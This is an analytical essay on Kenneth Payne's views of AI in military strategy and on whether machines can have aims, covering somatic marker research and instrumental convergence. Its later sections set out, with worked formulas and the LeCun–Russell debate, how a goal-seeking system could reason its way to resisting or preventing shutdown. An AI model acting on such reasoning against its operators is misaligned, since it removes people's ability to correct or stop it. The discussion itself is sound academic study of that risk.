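He had already given an example in Survival. People often find out what they want from a war, and how badly, only after the fighting starts, and wounded prestige sometimes decides it. A government might go to war to protect its oil exports and then, after losing a destroyer, want revenge. A machine that doesn't feel the insult would have to learn about the change from the people it serves. Payne asked whether it should then act on what they wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want later. He conceded that a machine without human motives would sometimes decide better than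 we do. But if the government really wants revenge, a machine that ignores that desire is no longer pursuing the government's aims.

### Why Payne thinks AI changes more than the bomb did

Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, reportedly said on hearing about the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. Payne disagrees. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued carefully that the bomb had revolutionized strategy. Once both superpowers could retaliate after a first strike, the loser of even a limited war could destroy the winner, so neither could be sure that a small war would stay small. Payne agrees that this made the threat of punishment far more powerful. But leaders still had to judge how far the other side would go with the same minds they had before the bomb.

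Some theorists of the 1950s and 1960s hoped to replace that judgment with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. According to Payne, the Americans in charge during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 behaved nothing like the decision-makers in the theory. They acted deliberately but tentatively, amid confusion and fear. Game theory could not take the emotion out of strategy, but Payne expected that AI would, and he saw this as "AI's true radicalism".

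The contrast holds only if machines make the decisions. A president who consults a machine can still decide in anger. Payne expected AI to work mainly at the tactical level for some time, so in 2018 the psychological revolution was mostly a forecast. It also rested on the assumption that AI would reason without anything like emotion, which was safer for a program that had learned Go by playing itself than for one that learns from human writing.

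### Would machines favor attack?

Payne predicted that AI would favor the offense, whereas nuclear weapons favor the defense if they can survive a first strike. One reason was that the attacker has the initiative, which might be enough to overwhelm a defense when the machines are fast and precise. The other was loss aversion, which he believes makes people fight harder for what they have than for what they hope to get. A machine without loss aversion would not give the defender this advantage.

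Removing loss aversion can make an attacker more persistent without changing how long a defender holds out. Suppose an island is worth 100 to each side, and people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. The attacker compares a gain of 100 with fighting losses that feel twice as large as they are, so she gives up once they exceed 50. To the defender, losing the island feels like losing 200, but his fighting losses also feel doubled, so he holds out until they reach 100. A planner without loss aversion would accept losses of up to 100 on either side, which doubles the attacker's limit and leaves the defender's unchanged.

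On these numbers the defender loses an advantage without the attacker gaining one. The result also depends on the machine not picking up loss aversion from the people who set its goals. Engineers who can deduct points for a lost ship can also make losing an island count double. Payne's premise about the machines themselves is also in doubt. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), his study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, cites an earlier paper of his with a title stating that prospect theory "emerges" in such models.

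The initiative could matter most against small nuclear forces. Britain keeps all its nuclear missiles on submarines, and Payne imagined shoals of underwater robots that could detect tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. If AI could find the submarines, an attacker might destroy the whole deterrent in one strike. In the Carnegie Council interview, he said he would also consider putting British missiles on land or aircraft. He didn't think anyone could disarm the United States this way. None of this depends on what a machine wants, because an admiral with ordinary human fears could use the same robots, and so could a defender hunting the attacker's submarines.

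In the same interview, Payne described a war game that suggests another route to attack. The research organization RAND had people play out a crisis in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies, imagining that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. As Payne remembered it, the players escalated quickly because each side assumed that the other would leave more to its machines, and each wanted to move first. As far as he knew, no computers took part. Payne acknowledged that one game can't show what would happen in a real crisis. But in this game the pressure to attack came from people's fear of the other side's machines, and that fear would remain even if the machines feared nothing.

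### Survival, company and good enough

In *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, Payne also looked ahead to artificial general intelligence, a machine that could handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Aaron Cross, a US Army major who reviewed the book for the Air and Space Power Journal, picks out three reasons Payne expected such a machine to behave in unfamiliar ways: it would have no survival instinct, it would not need to be social in the way people are, and it would maximize its reward, whereas people often "satisfice", or settle for something good enough.

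Given what Payne had written about missions, a machine without a survival instinct would still protect itself, but only for the sake of its mission. It would accept destruction whenever that served the mission better, which few soldiers would do. Payne later proposed a similar rule for military robots, described in *Warbots*, Salisbury's (2021) review of his book *I, Warbot*. Under this rule, a robot should sacrifice itself to protect the people on its side, unless doing so would harm the mission.

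A machine can also do without human social motives more easily than it can do without understanding them. To plan for a coalition, it doesn't have to enjoy the allies' company or want their respect, but it does have to predict what will offend them, or the coalition may break up.

The claim about maximizing needs qualifying, because engineers can write "good enough" into a goal. Imagine that a program earns one point if at least 90 of 100 tankers get through a strait, and nothing extra for the rest. Saving a ninety-first would not raise its score. But increasing the chance of getting 90 through from 99% to 99.9% would raise its expected score, so it might bomb another port to improve the odds. To prevent that, the engineers would also have to specify what probability is high enough, or deduct points for the bombing. Payne raised this kind of worry in Survival. Clausewitz had observed that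 real wars stay limited partly because the people fighting them have limited aims. A machine that escalates to meet a standard of credibility fixed in advance might not stop where its government would have.

According to Shaffer, Payne suggested combining human and machine intelligence so that the human part would supply motives and mental shortcuts. Cross points out that such a hybrid would still have our evolved psychology. It would presumably also have the overconfidence and injured pride that Payne found in Vietnam.

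### Good at tactics, poor at strategy

In *I, Warbot* (2021), Payne returned to creativity, using a classification by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. In Salisbury's summary, exploratory creativity discovers new things within a given range of possibilities, combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in new ways, and transformational creativity opens up a new range. Salisbury accepts that machines have exploratory creativity, thinks they only appear to have the combinatorial kind, and calls the transformational kind "entirely beyond AI". She concludes that AI belongs in tactics, not strategy, because winning a war isn't like winning a game with fixed rules.

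Payne was more guarded when Anja Kaspersen, interviewing him for the Carnegie Council, suggested that an AI could never be a true strategist. He replied that AI was a brilliant tactician but "a bit of a duffer" at strategy, and added "for now, at least". He said machines struggle with strategic questions such as what the other side is thinking, what it intends, how hard it will fight to keep what it has, and "What do I want, even?"

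Payne grouped these as matters of creativity, imagination and empathy. All of them except the last one require predicting an opponent, which a machine could get better at without wanting anything. Having evolved drives doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Payne told Kaspersen that during the Cuban crisis General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, urged President Kennedy to invade. When Kennedy asked how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would respond, LeMay said he would do nothing. The Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and Payne thinks they would probably have used them.

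Language models soon changed Payne's mind about prediction. In a later essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *Will machines make strategy?*, he describes asking a model whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The model's training data ended in the summer of 2021, before the invasion of February 2022. Nine times out of ten it rated an invasion "likely", which on the scale used in British intelligence means a probability of 60 to 79%. It cited President Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights. This is one question, and Payne already knew the answer when he asked it, so the result is weak evidence of how often such forecasts are right. But the model was reasoning about another mind, which AlphaGo never did.

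Payne concluded that these machines do not feel and did not evolve, but have absorbed some human psychology through language. He remained sure that they weren't conscious. He also still doubted their creativity, and complained that there was no landmark AI literature, music or art.

### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

AI has since produced original work of a high order in mathematics, such as Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some fixed c above zero, the time any method takes must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn). The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the hypothesis.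 An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with "no human input", and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

This is hard to describe as a machine searching options that people had laid out for it, since many results in the field assumed that no such algorithm existed. The paper's references range from satisfiability problems to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which suggests that the model drew on distant fields. Salisbury's claim that machines can't combine ideas or go beyond their original search no longer looks tenable.

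Payne's own claim is harder to refute because he made consciousness part of what creativity means. If he said that the model was still only calculating, then creativity in his sense wouldn't be needed for discovering things that experts thought impossible, and it would be unclear why a strategist needs it. He has a better reply in his remarks about Go, which he thought suited machines because it is so structured. Mathematics is far less confined than Go, but a computer can check a proof, as one did for the 3-SAT result, while nobody can check a war plan that way before the war.

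These discoveries don't settle the question of motivation. "No human input" describes how the model found the algorithm, and Anthropic didn't say in its statement who chose the problem. A person did choose the problem behind an earlier result. In August 2026 Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude didn't prove it, but combined several lines of earlier work to show that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis places them. The previous proven minimum was 41.6%.

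Sumner chose the problem and left the mathematical decisions to Claude. Over a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which are copies working on parts of a task. It had them look for counterexamples and download 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. It also volunteered to write a paper. In Payne's terms these are subordinate motivations, because they all served Sumner's task or the reporting of its results. To find a final aim of the machine's own, one would have to look for something it kept pursuing even when doing so no longer served any task.

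Payne's prediction about maximizing fits the episode less well. He expected machines to differ from us in their resolve and to have no notion of "good enough". Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner had to prompt it to try again. After that, he mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which seems to have helped Claude get past its initial doubts. Anthropic suggests that those doubts may have come from its training, where it learned how hard open problems are and how limited AI models were.

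## The stronger claim: aims require feeling and a living body

Payne allows that a machine might one day pursue ends of its own. Some writers think this is impossible for anything that has nothing to lose. T.wai's essay *War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence* calls machines "motivation-less" and denies that they have purposes. The usual argument is that choosing requires caring how things turn out, that caring is a kind of feeling, and that feelings evolved to keep a vulnerable body alive. On this view, nothing that happens in the strait can matter to the software that controls a minelayer, because it has no such body.

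This argument could be meant to show that people need emotion to decide well, that any agent would need it, or that only living things have interests, meaning that events can be good or bad for them. The best-known evidence comes from people with brain damage and bears most directly on the first claim.

### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

In 1848 a blasting accident drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. He survived with his intellect apparently intact, but he made risky financial decisions and could no longer hold down a job. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes a better-documented case, a patient known as EVR whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio studied. Because of a brain tumor, EVR had lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, on both sides. He scored normally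 or better on tests of memory, attention and even social knowledge, but he couldn't plan ahead and kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners.

Further tests found that EVR and similar patients had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings. Damasio suspected this was why they made bad decisions, and proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain it ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose a commander is choosing a route for a convoy, and a mine sank a ship in one of the channels last month. When she thinks of that channel, her body repeats some of its reaction to the loss, perhaps a tightening of the stomach. Her brain registers the reaction as a warning, and she drops the channel before working out its disadvantages, which leaves her fewer routes to compare carefully.

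The warning can work without her noticing it. It can also arise without a bodily reaction, because the brain can simulate the one it expects. Damasio called this the "as-if" loop. Someone without these markers would have to weigh every option by calculation. In a complicated situation he would either dither or choose something that other people would dismiss at once.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

EVR did well on existing laboratory tests, so Damasio's group needed one that he would fail. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card wins the player some money, and some cards also carry a penalty. The experimenters tell the player to win as much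 as possible and to avoid the worst decks, but they don't reveal which decks those are or that the game ends after 100 cards.

*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original payoffs card by card. For every ten cards they come to:

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
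| C | $50 | Five, totaling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The $100 decks therefore lose an average of $25 a card, and the $50 decks gain $25. In the 1994 experiment, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the $50 decks, while six patients with frontal damage kept preferring the $100 decks. EVR took the test several times and never improved.

The group then measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from arousal. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. Both groups reacted after they won or lost. The healthy players also began to react before they picked a card, and more strongly before picking from a $100 deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

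In the experiment reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), researchers stopped the game every ten cards and asked players what they thought was going on. Healthy players started to favor the good decks, and to react before choosing the bad ones, before they seemed to have any idea how the game worked. About 30% of them never worked it out but still played normally. Half of the patients did work it out and still chose badly. These results looked like strong support for Damasio, because the feeling apparently came before the knowledge, and the knowledge was not much use without it.

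### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa questions were too vague to bring out what players knew. They had 20 students rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick to one. Another 20 students answered the original questions and played about equally well, so answering the detailed questions probably didn't help the first group learn the game.

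Students who chose well could nearly always give figures that justified their choice. They identified the best decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring. Maia and McClelland accept that this doesn't prove conscious knowledge guided the choices. But it removes the main reason for thinking that an unconscious feeling must have guided them.

The Iowa group replied that the new study included no patients and no skin measurements. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) also said their central claim was that emotional signals assist reasoning, whether or not people are aware of them. Dunn and colleagues consider this a retreat from the group's earlier position. The revised claim is more plausible but harder to distinguish from other accounts of how people learn from wins and losses.

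The meaning of the skin response is also unclear. The $100 decks are worse than the $50 decks, but their results also vary more. In a 2002 study, Tomb, Hauser and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks varied more. Players still preferred the good decks, but now reacted more strongly before picking from them. The response may therefore be a reaction to risk. Damasio's group answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative, but then the player needs some other way to know which kind it is.

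The patients may instead have failed because they had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. The $100 decks look good at first, because someone who keeps choosing deck B wins $100 repeatedly before losing $1,250. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players. This result is hard to reconcile with Damasio's account, because patients who lacked a warning signal should have failed the reordered game too.

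### Does the body do any of the work?

If bodily reactions guide decisions, people who can't sense those reactions should decide badly. Dunn and colleagues review several studies that tested this. In one, six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nerves from producing reactions such as sweating, did better at the game than healthy players. In another, people with spinal cord injuries at the neck did as well as anyone else. Damasio's defenders can answer that signals still reach the brain through hormones or the facial muscles, or that the as-if loop takes over. Dunn and colleagues complain that so many alternative routes make the theory almost impossible to refute.

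The link between skin response and success is weak even in healthy people. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22, so the response accounts for about 5% of the differences in performance. They think the true figure may be lower, because journals tend to publish positive results. Much of the ongoing research on the hypothesis still can't show cause. Miranda, Duschek and Mata (2025), in *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states*, found that students who played well blinked less strongly at sudden noises. They tested 42 students and measured the blinks after the game, so the blinks are weak evidence of what guided the choices.

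Rolls has pressed a more basic objection since the 1990s. Damasio wrote of a squirrel that saw a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran". But the squirrel's brain must already have classed the cat as dangerous, or its body would not have reacted. The brain could then signal the legs directly, and waiting for a bodily reaction first only adds a delay. Damasio and his colleagues' answer was that the bodily system is ancient and has worked well. That may be why animals have it, but an engineer would not have to copy it.

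The card game itself requires very little. Suppose a program keeps an estimate V of what each deck pays. Each time it turns over a card with net result r, it updates the estimate for that deck:

V ← V + (r − V)/n

Here n is the number of cards the program has taken from the deck, including the latest one, so V is the deck's average result so far. After ten cards from each deck, the estimates are −25, −25, +25 and +25. If the program then picks whichever deck has the highest estimate, it will stay with the $50 decks for the remaining 60 cards. The Iowa group later used a similar learning algorithm to model the choices in its own data, and researchers have since given the game to language models.

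So damage to this part of the brain harms people's decisions, and emotion probably helps people act on what they know. The evidence doesn't show that emotion has to work through the body to do this, and the program shows that an agent can choose well without emotion, at least in a simple game. War is much less orderly, and Damasio always said that markers matter most when there are too many possibilities to calculate. But people who work on such problems also use shortcuts that involve no feeling, such as considering only the routes that worked last time.

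The game also can't show where aims come from, because the experimenters told everyone what to aim for. EVR had an aim, though he pursued it badly. He could want money and reach for the deck that seemed to offer more of it.

### Having something to lose

The philosopher Hans Jonas used metabolism to argue that aims require a living body. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he pointed out that an organism has to keep taking in matter and replacing its own parts, or it falls apart. Because its existence depends on what it does, food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants.

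Jonas was arguing partly against the founders of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, who had called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful because it corrects its own course. He replied that the torpedo only serves the purpose of the crew that fired it and has none of its own. A torpedo also continues to exist when it isn't running, whereas an organism soon ceases to exist if its internal processes stop.

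Biologists call the regulation that keeps an organism within livable limits homeostasis. An engineer can imitate it with an ordinary reward function. Suppose an underwater robot works best with its battery at a level h*, and its present level is h. Its distance from the best level is d = |h − h*|, and the engineer sets the reward equal to the fall in that distance:

r = d(before) − d(after)

If the best battery level is 80% and the robot charges from 30% to 50%, its distance from that level falls from 50 to 30 points and it gets a reward of 20. It will learn to look for charging stations. Jonas could still say that a flat battery is bad only for the robot's owner, who can recharge it next week with no harm done.

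Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio tried to narrow this gap in a 2019 paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They observed that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. They also complained that today's robots are "not designed to represent the internal state of their operations" (quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' 2019 blog post about the paper, *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence*). They proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could suffer damage, detect it and act to preserve themselves. They hoped this would give the robots an artificial equivalent of feeling, and so a reason to care about what they did.

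A navy might not want a mine-clearing robot that valued its own hull for its own sake, because the robot would have a reason to stay away from mines. Payne's proposed rule that robots should sacrifice themselves for the people on their side would also conflict with what the robot cared about most. The machines that Man and Damasio describe would come closer to having aims of their own than present software does, and this would make them less dependable as weapons.

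Self-maintenance is also probably not enough to give something interests. A flame keeps itself going by drawing in air and burning fuel, but few people would say that it has interests. Jonas's defenders can answer that a flame doesn't regulate itself, since it does nothing different when the fuel runs low. But a robot that found its own power and repaired its own hull would both maintain and regulate itself, so it would meet the stated condition without being alive. If it still had no interests, Jonas's defenders would need to name something else that living things have.

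Another difficulty is that many human aims have little to do with staying alive. A soldier may die for the honor of his regiment. Mayr's distinction applies here, because the need to survive may explain why there are creatures that care about things without being what they care about. A defender of Jonas could say that caring had to begin with survival and only later spread to other things. That may be true of how caring began in animals, but it doesn't show that caring couldn't begin any other way.

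#### Anil Seth on consciousness and life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth's work suggests what the self-repairing robot might lack. In *Being You* (2021), he describes the brain as constantly predicting the body's state in order to control it. On his account, emotions are how this regulation feels, and conscious experience is rooted in the drive to stay alive.

In a 2025 article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth questions the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. Software can move from one computer to another, but what a brain does is harder to separate from its living cells, because those cells are also keeping themselves alive. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things.

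Seth's argument is about consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. Extending it to aims requires the further premise that nothing can have an aim without being conscious. That premise looks false if having an aim means steadily pursuing a result and adjusting to obstacles. It is more plausible if having an aim means that the result matters to the agent, but then a planner could do almost everything a strategist does without having aims in this sense.

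### Emotion as an interrupt

Other researchers ask what emotions do, and whether something else could do it. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave an early answer in a 1967 paper, *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. He noted that people have many goals but can attend to only a few things at once. Such a mind needs a way to stop working on a goal, such as when the result is good enough or time has run out. It also needs a way to drop what it is doing when something urgent happens. Simon proposed that emotion is closely tied to this interruption. For example, a person planning next month's convoys hears an explosion, becomes frightened and stops planning.

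In *From Pain to Suffering*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (2005) similarly argued that pain protects the body by disrupting a person's other goals until she removes the cause. If she can't remove it, the disruption spreads until she can think of little else, which is what people call suffering. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia recognize pain but don't find it unpleasant, and Minsky suggests that they may have lost the machinery that lets it take over. In the same chapter, he quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that "real pain is bound up with the struggle to survive". The two claims are compatible if Dennett is describing where our pain came from and Minsky is describing how it works.

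Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on AI, thought robots would have emotions even if nobody deliberately built them in. In a 1981 paper with Monica Croucher, he argued that any robot with many motives and limited resources in a fast-changing world would need ways to generate, compare and interrupt its goals, and that emotional states would arise from how these mechanisms interact. In his slides *What kind of virtual machine is capable of human consciousness?*, he describes minds as products of evolution, "though artificial versions are possible too", and suggests that different designs would support different kinds of motivation and emotion.

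All three were functionalists in a broad sense, since they identified an emotion by what it does in the system. Adolphs and Andler defend this approach in present-day emotion research in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*. They start by treating emotions as internal states with causes and effects, and leave conscious feelings for separate study.

In 2016 Payne, a functionalist, rejected what he called Damasio's biological argument, the view that the brain's material matters at least as much as its function. He added that even if Damasio were right, engineers might one day build artificial networks from biological material. Damasio's paper with Man suggests that he was more open to artificial feeling than Payne's description implies.

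But Payne doubts that machines would need what Simon described, because a machine that runs many processes at once isn't limited by narrow attention as we are. This is a reasonable reply to part of Simon's argument, since a system with enough processors can keep planning next month's convoys while it tracks an incoming torpedo.

But the escort ship can still turn only one way, so the system needs priorities. Ordinary computers, even those with many processors, set priorities using interrupts, which are signals that make a processor suspend its current task when, say, the power is failing. Interrupts do part of what fear does, though they need not be called fear.

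An interrupt can put a failing power supply ahead of a print job only because an engineer ranked them. Simon's theory explains how an agent switches between goals, but it takes the most basic ones as given. In animals, natural selection supplied those goals, including getting food and avoiding injury. Jonas has the advantage here because he at least tries to explain why anything should matter to an agent.

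In Defence in Depth, Payne comes close to Jonas on this point. He writes that human motivations originate in our biology, and he expects our experience to have more in common with a bee's than with a machine's when the machine is spread over a network. This is consistent with his functionalism, because the bee and the human both have to keep a fragile body alive, and their minds are organized around that problem. A machine that faced the same problem might develop a similar organization, whatever it was made of.

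Interests and aims can also exist separately. An oak tree has interests in Jonas's sense, because drought is bad for it, but it doesn't plan anything. A chess program plans many moves ahead even though winning or losing makes no difference to it. Even if only living things have interests, the stronger claim still needs a further argument that a system without interests could never originate an aim.

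## The reply that aims can be learned or derived

Critics of the stronger claim answer that life is only one source of aims. Animals got aims from natural selection without anyone choosing them, and machines might get aims from training in the same way, sometimes against the wishes of the people who run it. An agent that has one aim can work out others by reasoning, and these may include staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings. If the critics are right, a machine with no body and no feelings could still pursue many of the things that people fight over.

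### A motive that nobody wrote

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function evolution would give to a learner. They separated the reward function, which an agent learns from while it lives, from fitness, which measures how well its whole life went. For a given agent, they defined the best reward function, r*, as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

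r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's complete history in one environment as it learns from the reward function r. F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E averages over the environments the agent might encounter. The formula does not require r* to resemble F.

To see what such a function looks like, they put a simple learner on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and drinking earned it nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink the thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which attached a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, over lives of 75,000 steps. This one did best:

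| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, and while it is hungry, being thirsty reduces its reward by an extra 0.04. The fitness measure doesn't penalize thirst, yet every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone did. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents with too strong a motive to drink didn't eat often enough.

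In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life, so it could not gain fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still penalized the agent less for opening a box than for leaving it shut. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and already knew how to get the food when it appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity in animals.

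These motives help because the learner is limited. An agent that understood the grid perfectly would walk to the water without them, as a step toward its next meal. A slow learner does better if it dislikes thirst for its own sake.

A defender of the stronger claim can point out that the researchers themselves included thirst in the description of the agent's state and chose the fitness measure. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation that leaves less to the experimenters. Its agents inherit a reward function from a parent, use it to learn, have children with slightly mutated versions, and die of hunger or old age. No central procedure selects which agents reproduce. The experimenters still wrote the rules of birth and death, but they did not decide what the agents should find rewarding.

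This weakens the contrast Payne drew by describing a machine's reward function as coming from outside. An animal's reward function also came from outside it, since no animal chose to find sugar sweet. Singh and colleagues add that an animal's reward signals arise inside its brain, whatever their history, and a robot's could arise inside the robot. Jonas could still object that thirst is only a number to the simulated agent. But that objection is about whether anything matters to the agent. Even if nothing does, the agent can have a motive that nobody specified.

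### Staying in operation for the sake of something else

A machine may also acquire aims by working out what its existing aim requires. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers act to prevent it. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea into what is now known as instrumental convergence. He expected many intelligent agents to pursue certain instrumental aims, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final aims in a wide range of situations.

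Suppose a navy uses a system to plan convoys, and the system's only aim is to get tankers through a strait. It expects 100 to get through this month if it keeps running, and 40 if its operators switch it off and do the planning by hand. It puts the chance of a shutdown at 10%. The number of tankers it expects to get through is therefore

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94

If it could make sure of staying on at a cost of two tankers, it would expect 98, so it would have a reason to do that. More generally, let V be what the agent expects to achieve if it keeps running, W what it expects to happen if it doesn't, p the chance of a shutdown and c the cost of preventing one. Prevention is worthwhile whenever

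p(V − W) > c

In the example, 6 is greater than 2. The system does not dread being switched off, and a system whose goal was to close the strait could make the same calculation with its own figures. The fear that the Athenian envoys described at Sparta was partly a forecast like this one.

The argument fails if the operators want to install a better planner that would get 120 tankers through, because V − W is then negative and the system has a reason to welcome its replacement. Few people would feel that way about a more capable successor, because fear of death doesn't depend on who would take over our work. The argument also fails if the system cares enough about something else. If the system considers interfering with its operators as bad as losing ten tankers, c rises from 2 to 12 and the system leaves the switch alone.

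### LeCun, Zador and Russell in 2019

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (September 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea of power-hungry machines. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in humans. In their view, intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them, and AI systems didn't need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They also argued that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, citing Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. The females live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

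The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the two occur together in humans because natural selection is competitive. He has described stories of AI takeover as projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence. He also thinks the stories are self-defeating, because they require engineers brilliant enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

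Bostrom agrees with all three that intelligence doesn't supply a final aim, but he disagrees about what happens once a machine has one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the same objection when LeCun shared the article on Facebook, in a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution then includes pressing the button. The robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

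LeCun replied that the robot's interest in its own survival would disappear once the coffee arrived. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, and thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. If the machine still misbehaved, people could add new terms to its objective, much as laws and education add to the motives that evolution gave us. As a last resort, they could build a second machine solely to stop the first, which he said would win because specialized machines beat general ones.

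Zador objected that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful, because they may retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have many gentler ways to protect itself. He compared Russell's solution to answering X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural or likely.

Zador thinks c in the formula is usually large, and LeCun expects designers to make it larger. Neither reply shows that a machine without evolved drives would have no reason to preserve itself. A car needs brakes only because it would otherwise keep moving. So Russell was right that a machine without a survival instinct could still preserve itself. But he assumed in his example that pressing the button had no downside and that only the coffee mattered, so we can't use it to judge how often a real machine would be in that position.

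They also disagreed about how likely people are to give a powerful machine the wrong objective. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both positions, since Facebook made the mistake and then changed the objective. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to mediate by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could solve the problem, while Russell was not.

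### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner, a researcher then at Oregon State University, found the exchange confused. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he complained that nobody had focused on the right question, which was how likely power-seeking is to be the best course in a given environment when one is unsure what the agent wants. By then he had a mathematical version of that question. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's power in a state s is

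POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

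Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in an "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The agent with more options has more power, even though no one has specified a goal for it.

The theorem counts reward functions. Suppose an agent maximizes its average reward in the long run and must end up either switched off or in harbor A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes, and being switched off gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

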